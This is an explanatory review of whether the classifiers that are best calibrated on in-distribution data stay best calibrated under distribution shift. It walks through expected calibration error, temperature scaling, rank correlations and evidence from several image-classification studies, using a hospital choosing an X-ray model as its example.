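# Whether calibration rankings on in-distribution data hold under distribution shift

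## Calibration error, distribution shift and model rankings

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or X-rays, into a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer, and a classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Developers usually check this on in-distribution data, meaning test data from the same source as the training data, but the person choosing a model often needs it for other data. For example, a hospital may want an X-ray classifier for its own scanner and patients, but have calibration figures for five models only on the developers' scans. Calibration will probably be worse on the hospital's scans, since nearly every study finds that it worsens under such a change. To choose a model, the hospital needs to know whether the one that is best calibrated on the developers'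 scans will also be best calibrated on its own.

### Calibration error and its sign

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the class that the model predicts, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the model's confidence. Perfect calibration then means

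$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This is top-label calibration, which concerns only the class the model gives the highest probability. A stricter definition also requires the probabilities of all the other classes to be right. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes the top-label version as slightly weaker but more practical, and most published rankings use it.

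Nobody can check the condition exactly, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share the same value. The usual way round this is to sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare mean confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those differences, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

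Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number that fall in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the mean confidence in that bin.

For example, a model might make 100 predictions that fall into two bins. The first bin has 40 predictions, with a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55. The second has 60, with a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80. The differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.08.

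Because the formula takes absolute values, ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The signed calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy over all predictions, so it is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. In the example, mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.70, so the gap is +0.08. This equals the ECE only because the model is overconfident in both bins. If the model had been right 65% of the time in the first bin, the ECE would still be 0.08, but the signed gap would drop to +0.04 because underconfidence there would partly cancel overconfidence in the other bin.

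A distribution shift usually lowers accuracy faster than confidence, which raises the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy). This worsens calibration for a model that starts out overconfident but at first improves it for one that starts out underconfident, so the shift can change their ranking. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. The signed gap was positive for almost every network and grew as the distortion got stronger.

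A low ECE does not make a model useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a program that returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular case. ECE is also an estimate, and its biases can change which model looks better. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) takes this problem as its starting point.

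### Temperature scaling

Much miscalibration is general overconfidence or underconfidence, which temperature scaling can correct with little computation. A network first produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the model's confidence is 0.88, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.73. The same class still has the highest logit, so every answer stays the same and so does the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

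To find the temperature, a developer takes labelled examples that the network did not train on and picks the $T$ that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood. Mattei and Loureiro show that this problem is easy, with a single best answer as long as the model gets at least one of the examples wrong. Guo and colleagues assume that the examples for fitting and the test data come from the same distribution, which is not true under a shift. Researchers who study shift normally fit the temperature on in-distribution data and don't refit it, since a user in the field would rarely have labelled examples of the shifted data. Lehmann and colleagues, for instance, set aside 400 clean images per classification dataset for fitting.

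Temperature scaling can also reorder models without any shift. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.85% for LeNet, a small, older network, and 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet. After scaling, the ECE was 2.02% for LeNet and 1.26% for the ResNet. Any claim about which model is better calibrated therefore needs to specify whether the figures are from before or after scaling.

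### Synthetic and natural shifts

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Researchers produce it in two main ways.

One way to create distribution shift is to corrupt the test images deliberately. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the most widely used set of such images. It is built from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each image is corrupted in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression artefacts, at five severities from 1 (mildest) to 5. This gives 75 corrupted versions of each image, all with the original label, and the benchmark's rules forbid training on them. Researchers can then measure how calibration changes as severity increases while everything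 else stays fixed.

Severity is a software setting, and the same setting can reduce accuracy by very different amounts depending on the type of corruption. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, mean accuracy was 0.84 on clean images, but at severity 3 it fell to 0.66 under motion blur, 0.34 under cloud and 0.15 under sensor noise. "Moderate severity" in one study may therefore be near-total failure in another. At the highest severity, the task is sometimes no longer clearly possible. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C for another purpose, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. If no model can recover the label, a calibration ranking is of little use, because the least confident model will rank best.

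The other way is to collect new data. Such natural shifts have no severity dial, but they are closer to what the hospital faces. Three of them reuse ImageNet's classes:

- ImageNetV2 is a fresh test set of 10,000 images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, drew it from the same photo-sharing site and roughly the same years as the original, and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could.
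- ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of the objects.
- ImageNet-A contains images that people recognise without trouble but that a particular network, ResNet-50, gets wrong. That makes it an awkward place to compare ResNet-50, and presumably its close relatives, with anything else.

Outside ImageNet, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled a benchmark of datasets whose shifts arise in real use.

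These shifts differ in kind as well as strength. ImageNetV2 was meant to have no shift, although the accuracy figures below show that it does, while sketches have hardly any texture in common with photographs. A model ranking that holds on ImageNetV2 could easily change on sketches.

### How to compare two orders

Suppose five models have the order A B C D E on clean data, best calibrated first, and the order B A C E D on shifted data. Kendall's tau measures how far the two agree by going through the models in pairs. Five models make ten pairs. A pair is concordant if the same model is ahead in both orders and discordant if the lead changes hands. Here A and B have swapped, and so have D and E, while the other eight pairs are as they were. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total:

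$$\tau = \frac{8 - 2}{10} = 0.6$$

A tau of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the concordant and discordant shares of pairs add up to 1 and differ by tau, so the concordant share is (1 + τ)/2. A tau of 0.6 therefore means that 80% of the pairs keep their order, and a tau of 0 means that half do, as expected by chance.

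The same calculation can be applied to the CIFAR-100 figures that Guo and colleagues report for five networks before and after temperature scaling. Five of the ten pairs of networks switch order after scaling, so tau is 0, even though the test images are the same.

*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on in-distribution medical images and again on images from other sources. Over 30 such comparisons, the mean tau between the two rankings was −0.06, meaning about 47% of pairs kept their order, and the agreement was not statistically significant in any of the 30. Each ranking compared methods applied to a single network, so rankings of different networks may behave differently.

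Tau has two weaknesses as a guide to choosing a model. First, it is imprecise when there are few models. A random ordering of five models has about a 12% chance (14 of 120 possible orders) of reaching a tau of 0.6 or more, and Lehmann and colleagues warn that even their 16 networks are too few to estimate any single value precisely. Second, tau gives no special weight to first place. In the example above, tau is fairly high, but A, the best model on clean data, is not the best under shift. If the shifted order had been A E D C B, tau would be −0.2 even though A would still be the best model.

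Some studies instead report Spearman's rho, which also ranges from −1 to 1 but is based on the square of the number of places each model moves. One model falling from first to last therefore lowers rho far more than several swaps between neighbours. For the five models above, rho is 0.8 and tau is 0.6, so a rho from one paper is not directly comparable with a tau from another. Some rank correlations in this literature do not compare the order of models at all. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (2020) uses Spearman's rho to relate calibration error to the intensity of the shift. A high value there means that error grows with the shift, but does not show which model is better calibrated.

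### Worse calibration, a new order and new distances

It is easy to slide between three different claims about what a shift does. One is that every model's calibration gets worse. Another is that the order of the models stays the same. The last is that the distances between them stay the same size, so that two models which were close together remain close together, whichever of them is ahead. Each can be true while the other two are false, as a pair of models with made-up ECE values shows:

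| Clean ECE (A, B) | Shifted ECE (A, B) | Both worse? | Order kept? | Size of distance kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.04 | 0.20, 0.10 | yes | no | no |
| 0.02, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.06 | no | yes | no |
| 0.02, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.02 | no | no | yes |

The clearest evidence is about accuracy, not calibration. When Recht and colleagues tested existing ImageNet models on a new test set, ImageNetV2, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The gaps between models widened, with each one-point lead on the original test set growing to about 1.1 points on the new one. In a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, each one-point lead grew to about 1.7 points.

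*Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) reports the ECE of a CIFAR-10 network with and without temperature scaling. On clean images, ECE was 0.015 without scaling and 0.003 with it. On corrupted images, it was 0.148 without scaling and 0.107 with it. Both versions got much worse, but the scaled one remained better calibrated. The absolute difference in ECE more than tripled, from 0.012 to 0.041, while the ratio between the two fell from 5 to about 1.4.

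The hospital would use the size of the calibration error under shift to help decide whether to trust any of the five models' confidences, and the gaps between models to help decide whether the better model is worth a higher price. Only the ranking determines which model to pick, and a paper can show a steep rise in every model's ECE without giving any evidence about the ranking.

Three studies reach different conclusions about whether calibration rankings hold under distribution shift. Minderer and colleagues found that, across network architectures, the models that were best calibrated on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted test sets, which would make in-distribution data a fair guide. Ovadia and colleagues, who compared methods for estimating a network's uncertainty, found that good calibration on in-distribution data does not guarantee good calibration on shifted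 data, which would make an in-distribution ranking a poor basis for choosing a method. Lehmann and colleagues found that the ECE ranking on clean data was almost unrelated to the ranking under cloud of severity 3 (a tau of 0.07), whereas the ranking at severity 3 largely held at severity 5 (0.72). This suggests that anyone who needs a ranking for shifted data should measure it on shifted data.

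## The case that the best-calibrated models stay best calibrated

The best evidence for trusting a calibration ranking from clean data comes from Minderer and colleagues, who found that the best calibrated architectures among the image classifiers of 2021 remained the best calibrated under shift. If that holds generally, the hospital choosing among five X-ray classifiers can find the best calibrated one without labelled scans of its own.

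Accuracy rankings roughly hold under distribution shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that accuracy on in-distribution data strongly predicts accuracy on shifted data. The correlation held across architectures, training set sizes and training durations, and for satellite and wildlife images as well as variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It was weaker for some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for a set of tissue slides. Calibration rankings might also hold if calibration is a stable trait of a model's design and training. Calibration is a harder case, though, because a shift nearly always lowers accuracy but can raise or lower calibration error.

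### The models and the tests

Minderer and colleagues' main comparison covers seven model families. The members of a family share an architecture and a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The appendix lists 24 models in these families:

| Family | Type of network | Models listed | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | simple fully connected layers applied to patches of the image | 4 | 60–590 |
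| ViT (Vision Transformer) | the transformer design from language models, applied to patches of the image | 5 | 87–633 |
| BiT (Big Transfer) | large ResNets with pretraining on a very large labelled image collection | 5 | 26–937 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | convolutional networks with pretraining on photographs and their hashtags | 4 | 88–829 |
| SimCLR | ResNets with pretraining on unlabelled images | 3 | 26–384 |
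| CLIP | networks trained on pairs of images and captions | 2 | 26–88 |
| AlexNet | the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 | 1 | 62 |

A convolutional network passes small filters across the image, and until about 2020 nearly every strong image classifier worked this way. MLP-Mixer and ViT don't use convolutions, so the study compares the established design with two newer ones.

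The researchers randomly split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using 10,000 to fit each model's temperature and the other 40,000 to measure ECE. They kept this temperature for the shifted tests, which were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and the 75 corrupted datasets of ImageNet-C. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so the researchers dropped the logits of the other 800 for those tests.

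They computed ECE with 100 bins, each holding the same number of predictions. Each bin therefore has 400 images on clean ImageNet but only 75 on ImageNet-A, which makes the ImageNet-A figures noisier.

Minderer and colleagues report ECE before and after temperature scaling, but base most of their comparisons on the scaled figures. They argue that general over- or underconfidence hides other differences between models. The ranking they mainly defend is therefore of scaled models, and a buyer who compares two models' raw confidences is using a different ranking.

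### The order between families

The newest models were among the best calibrated on clean ImageNet, particularly the two families without convolutions. This was surprising at the time because larger, more accurate networks in the previous generation had tended to be worse calibrated.

Under corruption, ECE after scaling rose in every family, but it rose more slowly for MLP-Mixer and ViT. These families were already the best calibrated, and their advantage grew as the corruption became more severe. On the natural shifts, the best-calibrated architectures were also broadly the ones that had been best calibrated on ImageNet.

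The results are published as plots, but the appendix also gives a fitted curve for each family relating its ECE to its error rate, which allows a rough comparison. At a 50% error rate on corrupted images, the curves give an ECE of about 0.05 for ViT and MLP-Mixer and about 0.09 for BiT and ResNeXt-WSL. SimCLR, which is convolutional, also has an ECE of about 0.05, so the absence of convolutions can't fully explain the lower values. At the same error rate on the other test sets (ImageNet and the three natural shifts), the curves give ECEs between 0.10 and 0.13 for ViT, MLP-Mixer, BiT and ResNeXt-WSL, with much wider margins of error. The newer families are therefore clearly better calibrated at equal accuracy on synthetic corruptions, but their lead is hard to detect on natural shifts.

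Minderer and colleagues also found that the models that were Pareto-optimal on ImageNet, meaning that no other model beat them on both accuracy and calibration, remained Pareto-optimal on the shifted sets. This is useful for drawing up a shortlist, because a model that is worse than another on both measures on clean data is unlikely to become the right choice under shift.

The stability of the Pareto-optimal set is weaker evidence about calibration than it looks. The most accurate model in any comparison is Pareto-optimal however badly calibrated it is, because no other model beats it on accuracy. Suppose model A has 0.85 accuracy and 0.02 ECE on clean data, while model B has 0.80 accuracy and 0.03 ECE. Under a shift, A moves to 0.70 accuracy and 0.15 ECE, and B moves to 0.60 accuracy and 0.08 ECE. A is still Pareto-optimal, even though B is now much better calibrated. Accuracy rankings tend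 to hold under shift, so some of the set's stability comes from accuracy alone.

### The reversal within families

In the same study, however, the larger models within most families were slightly worse calibrated than the smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated under strong corruption.

The differences in calibration on clean data are small. The largest ViT, H/14, had an ECE of 0.017 on ImageNet, against 0.010 for the much smaller B/32, although its error rate was far lower (11.8% against 19.4%). Longer pretraining had a similar effect to greater size. For one BiT network, it cut the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. As corruption got stronger, the ranking by size reversed in most families, most clearly after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues conclude that the calibration of larger models is more robust to shift.

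So the order held between families and reversed within them. These two findings are compatible, as a made-up example with two families of three sizes shows:

| Model | Clean ECE | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Family P, small | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| Family P, medium | 0.013 | 0.07 |
| Family P, large | 0.017 | 0.06 |
| Family Q, small | 0.030 | 0.16 |
| Family Q, medium | 0.035 | 0.14 |
| Family Q, large | 0.040 | 0.12 |

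Every model in family P is better calibrated than every model in family Q, on both kinds of data. That gives nine concordant pairs. The six pairs inside the families are all discordant, so

$$\tau = \frac{9 - 6}{15} = 0.2$$

The clean ranking looks nearly worthless as a guide to the ranking under shift if you consider only the tau, and perfect if you consider only the family averages.

The reversal within families lowers the overall tau less when more families are included. The 24 models in the appendix's list make 276 pairs, only 36 of them within a family. If every pair between families kept its order and every pair within a family reversed, tau would still be 0.74. The real value is probably lower, since families overlap and some pairs between them will have switched too. Even so, tau could be fairly high over a varied set of models when the ranking is backwards for anyone choosing a size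 within a family.

If the hospital's five classifiers come from five developers and have different architectures, the 2021 results favour choosing by clean ECE. If they are five sizes of one product, the same results suggest that the one with the lowest clean ECE could be the worst calibrated on difficult scans.

A cost analysis by Minderer and colleagues offers a partial defence. They considered a user who can either accept a model's answer or refer the case to a human, with separate costs for a wrong answer and a referral. The larger of the two ViT models above had the lower overall cost at every combination of costs and referral rates they tested, because its better accuracy outweighed its worse calibration. They also compared a ResNeXt-WSL model with a ViT model whose error rate was 0.03 higher but whose ECE was 0.03 lower. The ResNeXt-WSL model, which was more accurate, had the lower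 overall cost in most settings.

A user who chose by total cost on clean data would therefore usually pick the larger model of a family, which also tends to be better calibrated under strong corruption. The reversal mainly misleads users who choose by ECE alone. This is a good argument for picking the larger model, but it gives little support to the claim that clean ECE is a reliable guide, because the larger model's lower total cost comes mainly from its accuracy.

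### How much the 2021 evidence can bear

Minderer and colleagues give no rank correlation between clean and shifted ECE. They base their claim about the models' order on scatter plots, with one point per model and one colour per family. The plots show the broad pattern clearly, but they don't settle how many pairs of models switched places or whether the agreement was as close on ImageNet-A as on ImageNetV2.

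Seven families is also a small sample. If two of the seven lead on clean data and a shift reordered the families at random, the same two would have a 1 in 21 chance of still leading. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but not a negligible one. The several shifted sets aren't independent tests, because they use the same models and mostly pictures of the same kinds of object.

The main plots leave out an eighth model family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which appears in the appendix. These models are underconfident on clean images, and before temperature scaling their ECE falls as corruption gets stronger. Including them would have changed the order of the unscaled models. After scaling, their calibration error rises with severity, as it does for the other families. Minderer and colleagues give this as one reason for comparing models after scaling.

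It is also unclear which property of a model family carries over, because families differ in architecture, pretraining data and training method all at once. Minderer and colleagues varied the pretraining data for BiT models from 1 million to 13 million images and found little consistent effect on clean calibration. But Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Beyond Accuracy*, found that models trained on the larger collection ImageNet comes from were better calibrated than models trained on ImageNet. If training data are part of the cause, a new model with a familiar architecture but a different training set may not rank where the rest of its family does.

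The study's appendix links to the trained models where these are available, so researchers should be able to get better evidence on whether the ranking holds. They could calculate Kendall's tau for each shifted dataset, once over all pairs of models and once over pairs within a family, instead of judging the ranking by eye.

*Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, states the study's finding more broadly than the results support. It says that models with better in-distribution calibration were also better calibrated on out-of-distribution benchmarks, which is true when comparing different architectures but often false when comparing two sizes of the same architecture.

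### Repeating the comparison on newer models

Later studies have rarely repeated the test directly. Hesse and colleagues evaluated 326 ImageNet models, far more than the main 2021 comparison, but measured calibration only on clean images. Their robustness scores measure how much accuracy a model keeps under a shift, so they can't be used to check whether the calibration ranking holds.

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic compared a ViT with a ResNet under a shift by changing the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet images in steps from −50% to +50%. On one of their calibration measures, the ViT was better at every brightness level, which agrees with the 2021 result. On another, which model was better depended on the brightness. Two models and one mild distortion can't establish much either way. The researchers also expected the ranking to stay the same, since they were using brightness to test the measures.

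The closest thing to a replication is *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), which tested three established image networks (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) and three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet and 97 shifted datasets. The shifted datasets were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and 19 kinds of corruption at five severities each.

Before scaling, the 2021 pattern does not hold. On clean ImageNet, the older ViT had an ECE of 0.038, and the newer, more accurate ConvNeXt had 0.094. On ImageNetV2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models, which start out underconfident, and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The ViT's lead of 0.056 therefore shrank to at most 0.018 and may have disappeared. On ImageNet-A, calibration got much worse for the older models and hardly changed for the newer ones, with ConvNeXt improving slightly. Choosing the ViT for its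 lower unscaled ECE on clean ImageNet would probably have been a mistake.

After temperature scaling, the result is much closer to that of Minderer and colleagues. ConvNeXt's clean ECE drops to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021, so ConvNeXt is now slightly ahead. Under severe shift, the newer models as a group still have lower ECE than the older ones after recalibration. Six models provide only modest support, but these results suggest that the 2021 finding holds better for temperature-scaled models than for models as released.

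Hekler and colleagues also retrained four of the architectures on medical images: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. On all four datasets, the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers (ViT and BEiT). A family's ranking on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to its ranking on a different task after retraining, and the hospital would need to start from figures measured on X-rays. ConvNeXt and BEiT also lost their unusual behaviour under shift once retrained on skin images, so Hekler and colleagues attribute that behaviour to pretraining on large amounts of similar data rather than to architecture.

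In the skin-lesion task, however, ConvNeXt had the lowest calibration error of the four types of network both before and after the researchers applied 15 kinds of corruption to the images. BEiT's error grew the least, but it remained higher than ConvNeXt's.

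## The case that calibration on familiar data does not predict calibration elsewhere

In a large study, Ovadia and colleagues compared methods for producing confidences from the same network and concluded that better calibration on clean data does not usually carry over to shifted data. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) reports that, across more than 31,000 fine-tuned image networks, calibration carried over worst of all the measures tested. On this evidence, the hospital's five calibration figures would be of little use for its own scans.

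### Seven methods on the same network

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven methods for estimating a network's uncertainty:

- The plain network uses its highest softmax probability as its confidence.
- Temperature scaling adjusts that confidence with one temperature, fitted on clean data.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network, repeats the prediction many times (128 on CIFAR-10) and averages the results.
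- An ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks that started training from different random weights.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, then averages predictions over many random draws.
- Two cheaper methods, last-layer dropout and last-layer SVI, apply the same ideas only at the end of the network.

Dropout, ensembles and SVI average the predictions of several versions of a network, which can lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs because the predictions differ more there. With two classes, cat and dog, if two networks both give "cat" a probability of 0.9, the average for "cat" is 0.9. If one gives 0.9 to "cat" and the other gives 0.9 to "dog", the average for each class is 0.5. A single network with a fixed temperature makes only one prediction per input, so its confidence can't be lowered in this way.

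The image tests used LeNet on MNIST (handwritten digits), a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. The researchers rotated the digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. They corrupted the other two test sets in 16 ways at five severities, which gives 80 corrupted versions of each.

They also tested a network that predicts clicks on advertisements, using 37 million records from the company Criteo. They created the shift by replacing entries in the records with random ones, and varied the probability of replacement to control the shift's strength.

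The text experiment can't show whether a calibration ranking holds. The researchers trained a small language network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then gave it posts on ten other topics. None of its possible answers was correct for those posts, so the researchers couldn't compare its confidence with its accuracy. They could only check whether each method's confidence fell, and only the ensemble's did so consistently.

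### Where temperature scaling falls behind

Like Guo and colleagues, Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave good calibration on clean test data, and it still did so under slight shifts. They plot the clean figures and tabulate only the shifted ones, as quartiles over the corrupted versions of each test set:

| ECE | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
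|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
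| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Each method has its own quartiles, so the figures in a column don't all come from the same corruptions. Generally, the lower quartile reflects mild corruption and the upper quartile severe corruption. Full SVI is missing for ImageNet because the researchers found it difficult to get working on larger datasets.

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling has a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile (0.022 against 0.031), but a higher ECE at the median (0.049 against 0.037) and the upper quartile (0.180 against 0.110). A developer who compared the two on mildly corrupted images would therefore have picked the one that does much worse on badly corrupted images. On ImageNet, the ensemble already has the lower ECE at the lower quartile, and the gap grows from 0.009 to 0.076.

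An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, which might by itself explain its advantage. To check this, the researchers doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The larger networks were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from its first five members.

The rest of the ranking is more stable than the comparison between temperature scaling and the ensemble suggests. The rankings at the lower and upper quartiles have a tau of 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 on ImageNet, so about 80% of pairs keep their order. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble overtakes dropout, temperature scaling and SVI, which accounts for three of the four pairs that switch. The ensemble replaces dropout in first place on both datasets. These figures compare mild with severe corruption, and the agreement between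 clean and corrupted data could be weaker. Still, the changes look more like one method rising than a general reshuffle.

On images, temperature scaling always improved on the plain network, but on the shifted advertising records it made calibration worse. Its ECE was higher than the plain network's at all three quartiles (0.055 against 0.041, 0.113 against 0.097, and 0.149 against 0.135).

The most dramatic reversal was on handwritten digits, though it appeared in the Brier score rather than ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, so it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. SVI was the least accurate method on the clean test set but had by far the best Brier score under strong shift. Nearly every method except the plain network also beat temperature scaling on shifted digits.

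### What stays "mostly consistent"

Ovadia and colleagues report two findings that seem to conflict. They find that better calibration and accuracy on clean data do not usually lead to better calibration under shift, but also that the relative order of the methods is "mostly consistent" across their experiments, except on MNIST.

The second finding compares the ranking of methods across datasets, not between clean and shifted data. In discussing the image results, the researchers say that ensembles do best on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while SVI does best on MNIST. They mean that the methods rank similarly on corrupted CIFAR-10 and corrupted ImageNet, which can be true even if neither ranking resembles the one on clean images. For example, if temperature scaling narrowly beat the ensemble on both clean datasets and lost to it on both corrupted ones, the ranking would be consistent across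 datasets but would reverse under shift.

Method rankings by ECE alone are only moderately consistent across datasets. Six methods appear in the tables for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 11 of their 15 pairs have the same order by median ECE, a Kendall's tau of 0.47. Between CIFAR-10 and the advertising data, 13 of 20 pairs have the same order, excluding one tie. The plain network ranks fifth of seven on CIFAR-10 but second on the advertising data.

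Whether ensembles do best also depends on the measure. CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the advertising data give nine comparisons, one for each quartile of each dataset. The ensemble has the lowest Brier score in eight of them but the lowest ECE in only three, while dropout has the lowest ECE in five. A developer who wanted accurate and reasonably calibrated predictions could rely on the ensemble, but the choice would be harder for one who cared only about ECE.

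These results all compare methods applied to the same network architecture. They don't contradict Minderer and colleagues' finding that the order of model families held, because two methods on one network can respond to a shift very differently even when families keep their order. Ovadia and colleagues don't report a rank correlation between clean and shifted ECE, so their first finding is a judgement from plots. Wenzel and colleagues did calculate such correlations, in a much larger study.

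### Fine-tuning on 36 datasets

Developers usually build an image classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on ImageNet and training it further on their own, smaller dataset. Wenzel and colleagues studied what happens when the data shift after fine-tuning, as they might for a hospital whose X-ray classifier began as an ImageNet model.

The researchers grouped 36 datasets into ten tasks. The datasets within a task have the same classes but come from different places or have different styles. In most tasks, they fine-tuned a network on one dataset, then tested it on held-out images from that dataset and on each of the others. Four datasets came from the WILDS benchmark, which supplies its own in-distribution and shifted test sets.

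| Task | Images | Pairs of in-distribution and shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 12 |
| VLCS | photographs from four collections | 12 |
| DomainNet | objects in six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 30 |
| Office-Home | everyday objects in four styles | 12 |
| SVIRO | simulated interiors of ten cars | 90 |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife camera pictures from four locations | 12 |
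| Four WILDS tasks | tissue slides, satellite images, wildlife cameras, cell microscopy | 4 |

The nine architectures were three convolutional networks (ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNetV2), three transformers (ViT, DeiT and Swin Transformer), and three networks built mainly from fully connected layers (MLP-Mixer, ResMLP and gMLP). The researchers trained 24 versions of each architecture on each full dataset, varying the learning rate, the length of training, the random alterations to the training images, and whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. They trained other versions on only 10 or 100 images per class.

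### How the averaged correlation works

Wenzel and colleagues used Spearman's rho to measure how well one measurement predicts another. To see how well clean ECE predicts shifted ECE, they took one pair of datasets, ranked the fine-tuned networks by ECE on the in-distribution test set and again on the shifted one, and calculated rho between the two orders. They repeated this for all 172 pairs, averaged the results within each task, and then gave every task the same weight:

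$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{1}{|T_t|} \sum_{i \in T_t} \rho_i$$

Here $T_t$ is the set of dataset pairs in task $t$, $|T_t|$ is its size, and $\rho_i$ is the rank correlation for pair $i$. The researchers did the same for every combination of measures and kinds of data, and put the results in one large matrix.

Putting all the networks into a single ranking could have been misleading. Suppose that on an easy pair of datasets, every network has an ECE of about 0.02 on familiar images and 0.05 on shifted ones, and that on a hard pair the figures are about 0.10 and 0.30. Within each pair, the order on familiar images might be unrelated to the order on shifted images. A ranking of all the networks together would still show a strong correlation, because every network on the hard pair has high errors on both kinds of image. That correlation would reflect how hard the data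 are, so it wouldn't help in choosing between networks for the same data.

Weighting the tasks equally also affects the score. SVIRO supplies 90 of the 172 pairs, so a simple average over pairs would mostly reflect simulated car interiors. But with equal weights, the single pair in each WILDS task counts for a tenth of the score, as much as all 90 SVIRO pairs together. The researchers warn that the average can't be interpreted as a correlation in the usual sense.

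### What predicted calibration on shifted data

Of the measures that Wenzel and colleagues tested, expected calibration error (ECE) carried over worst from in-distribution to shifted data. Error on adversarial images, which have small alterations designed to fool the network, carried over best. The other measures included classification error and negative log-likelihood, which penalizes giving the correct class a low probability.

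For classification error, the average rho between familiar and shifted data was 0.49, so the value for ECE must be lower. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, even a rho of 0.49 means that only about two thirds of pairs of networks keep their order, compared with half by chance. The share is presumably smaller for ECE.

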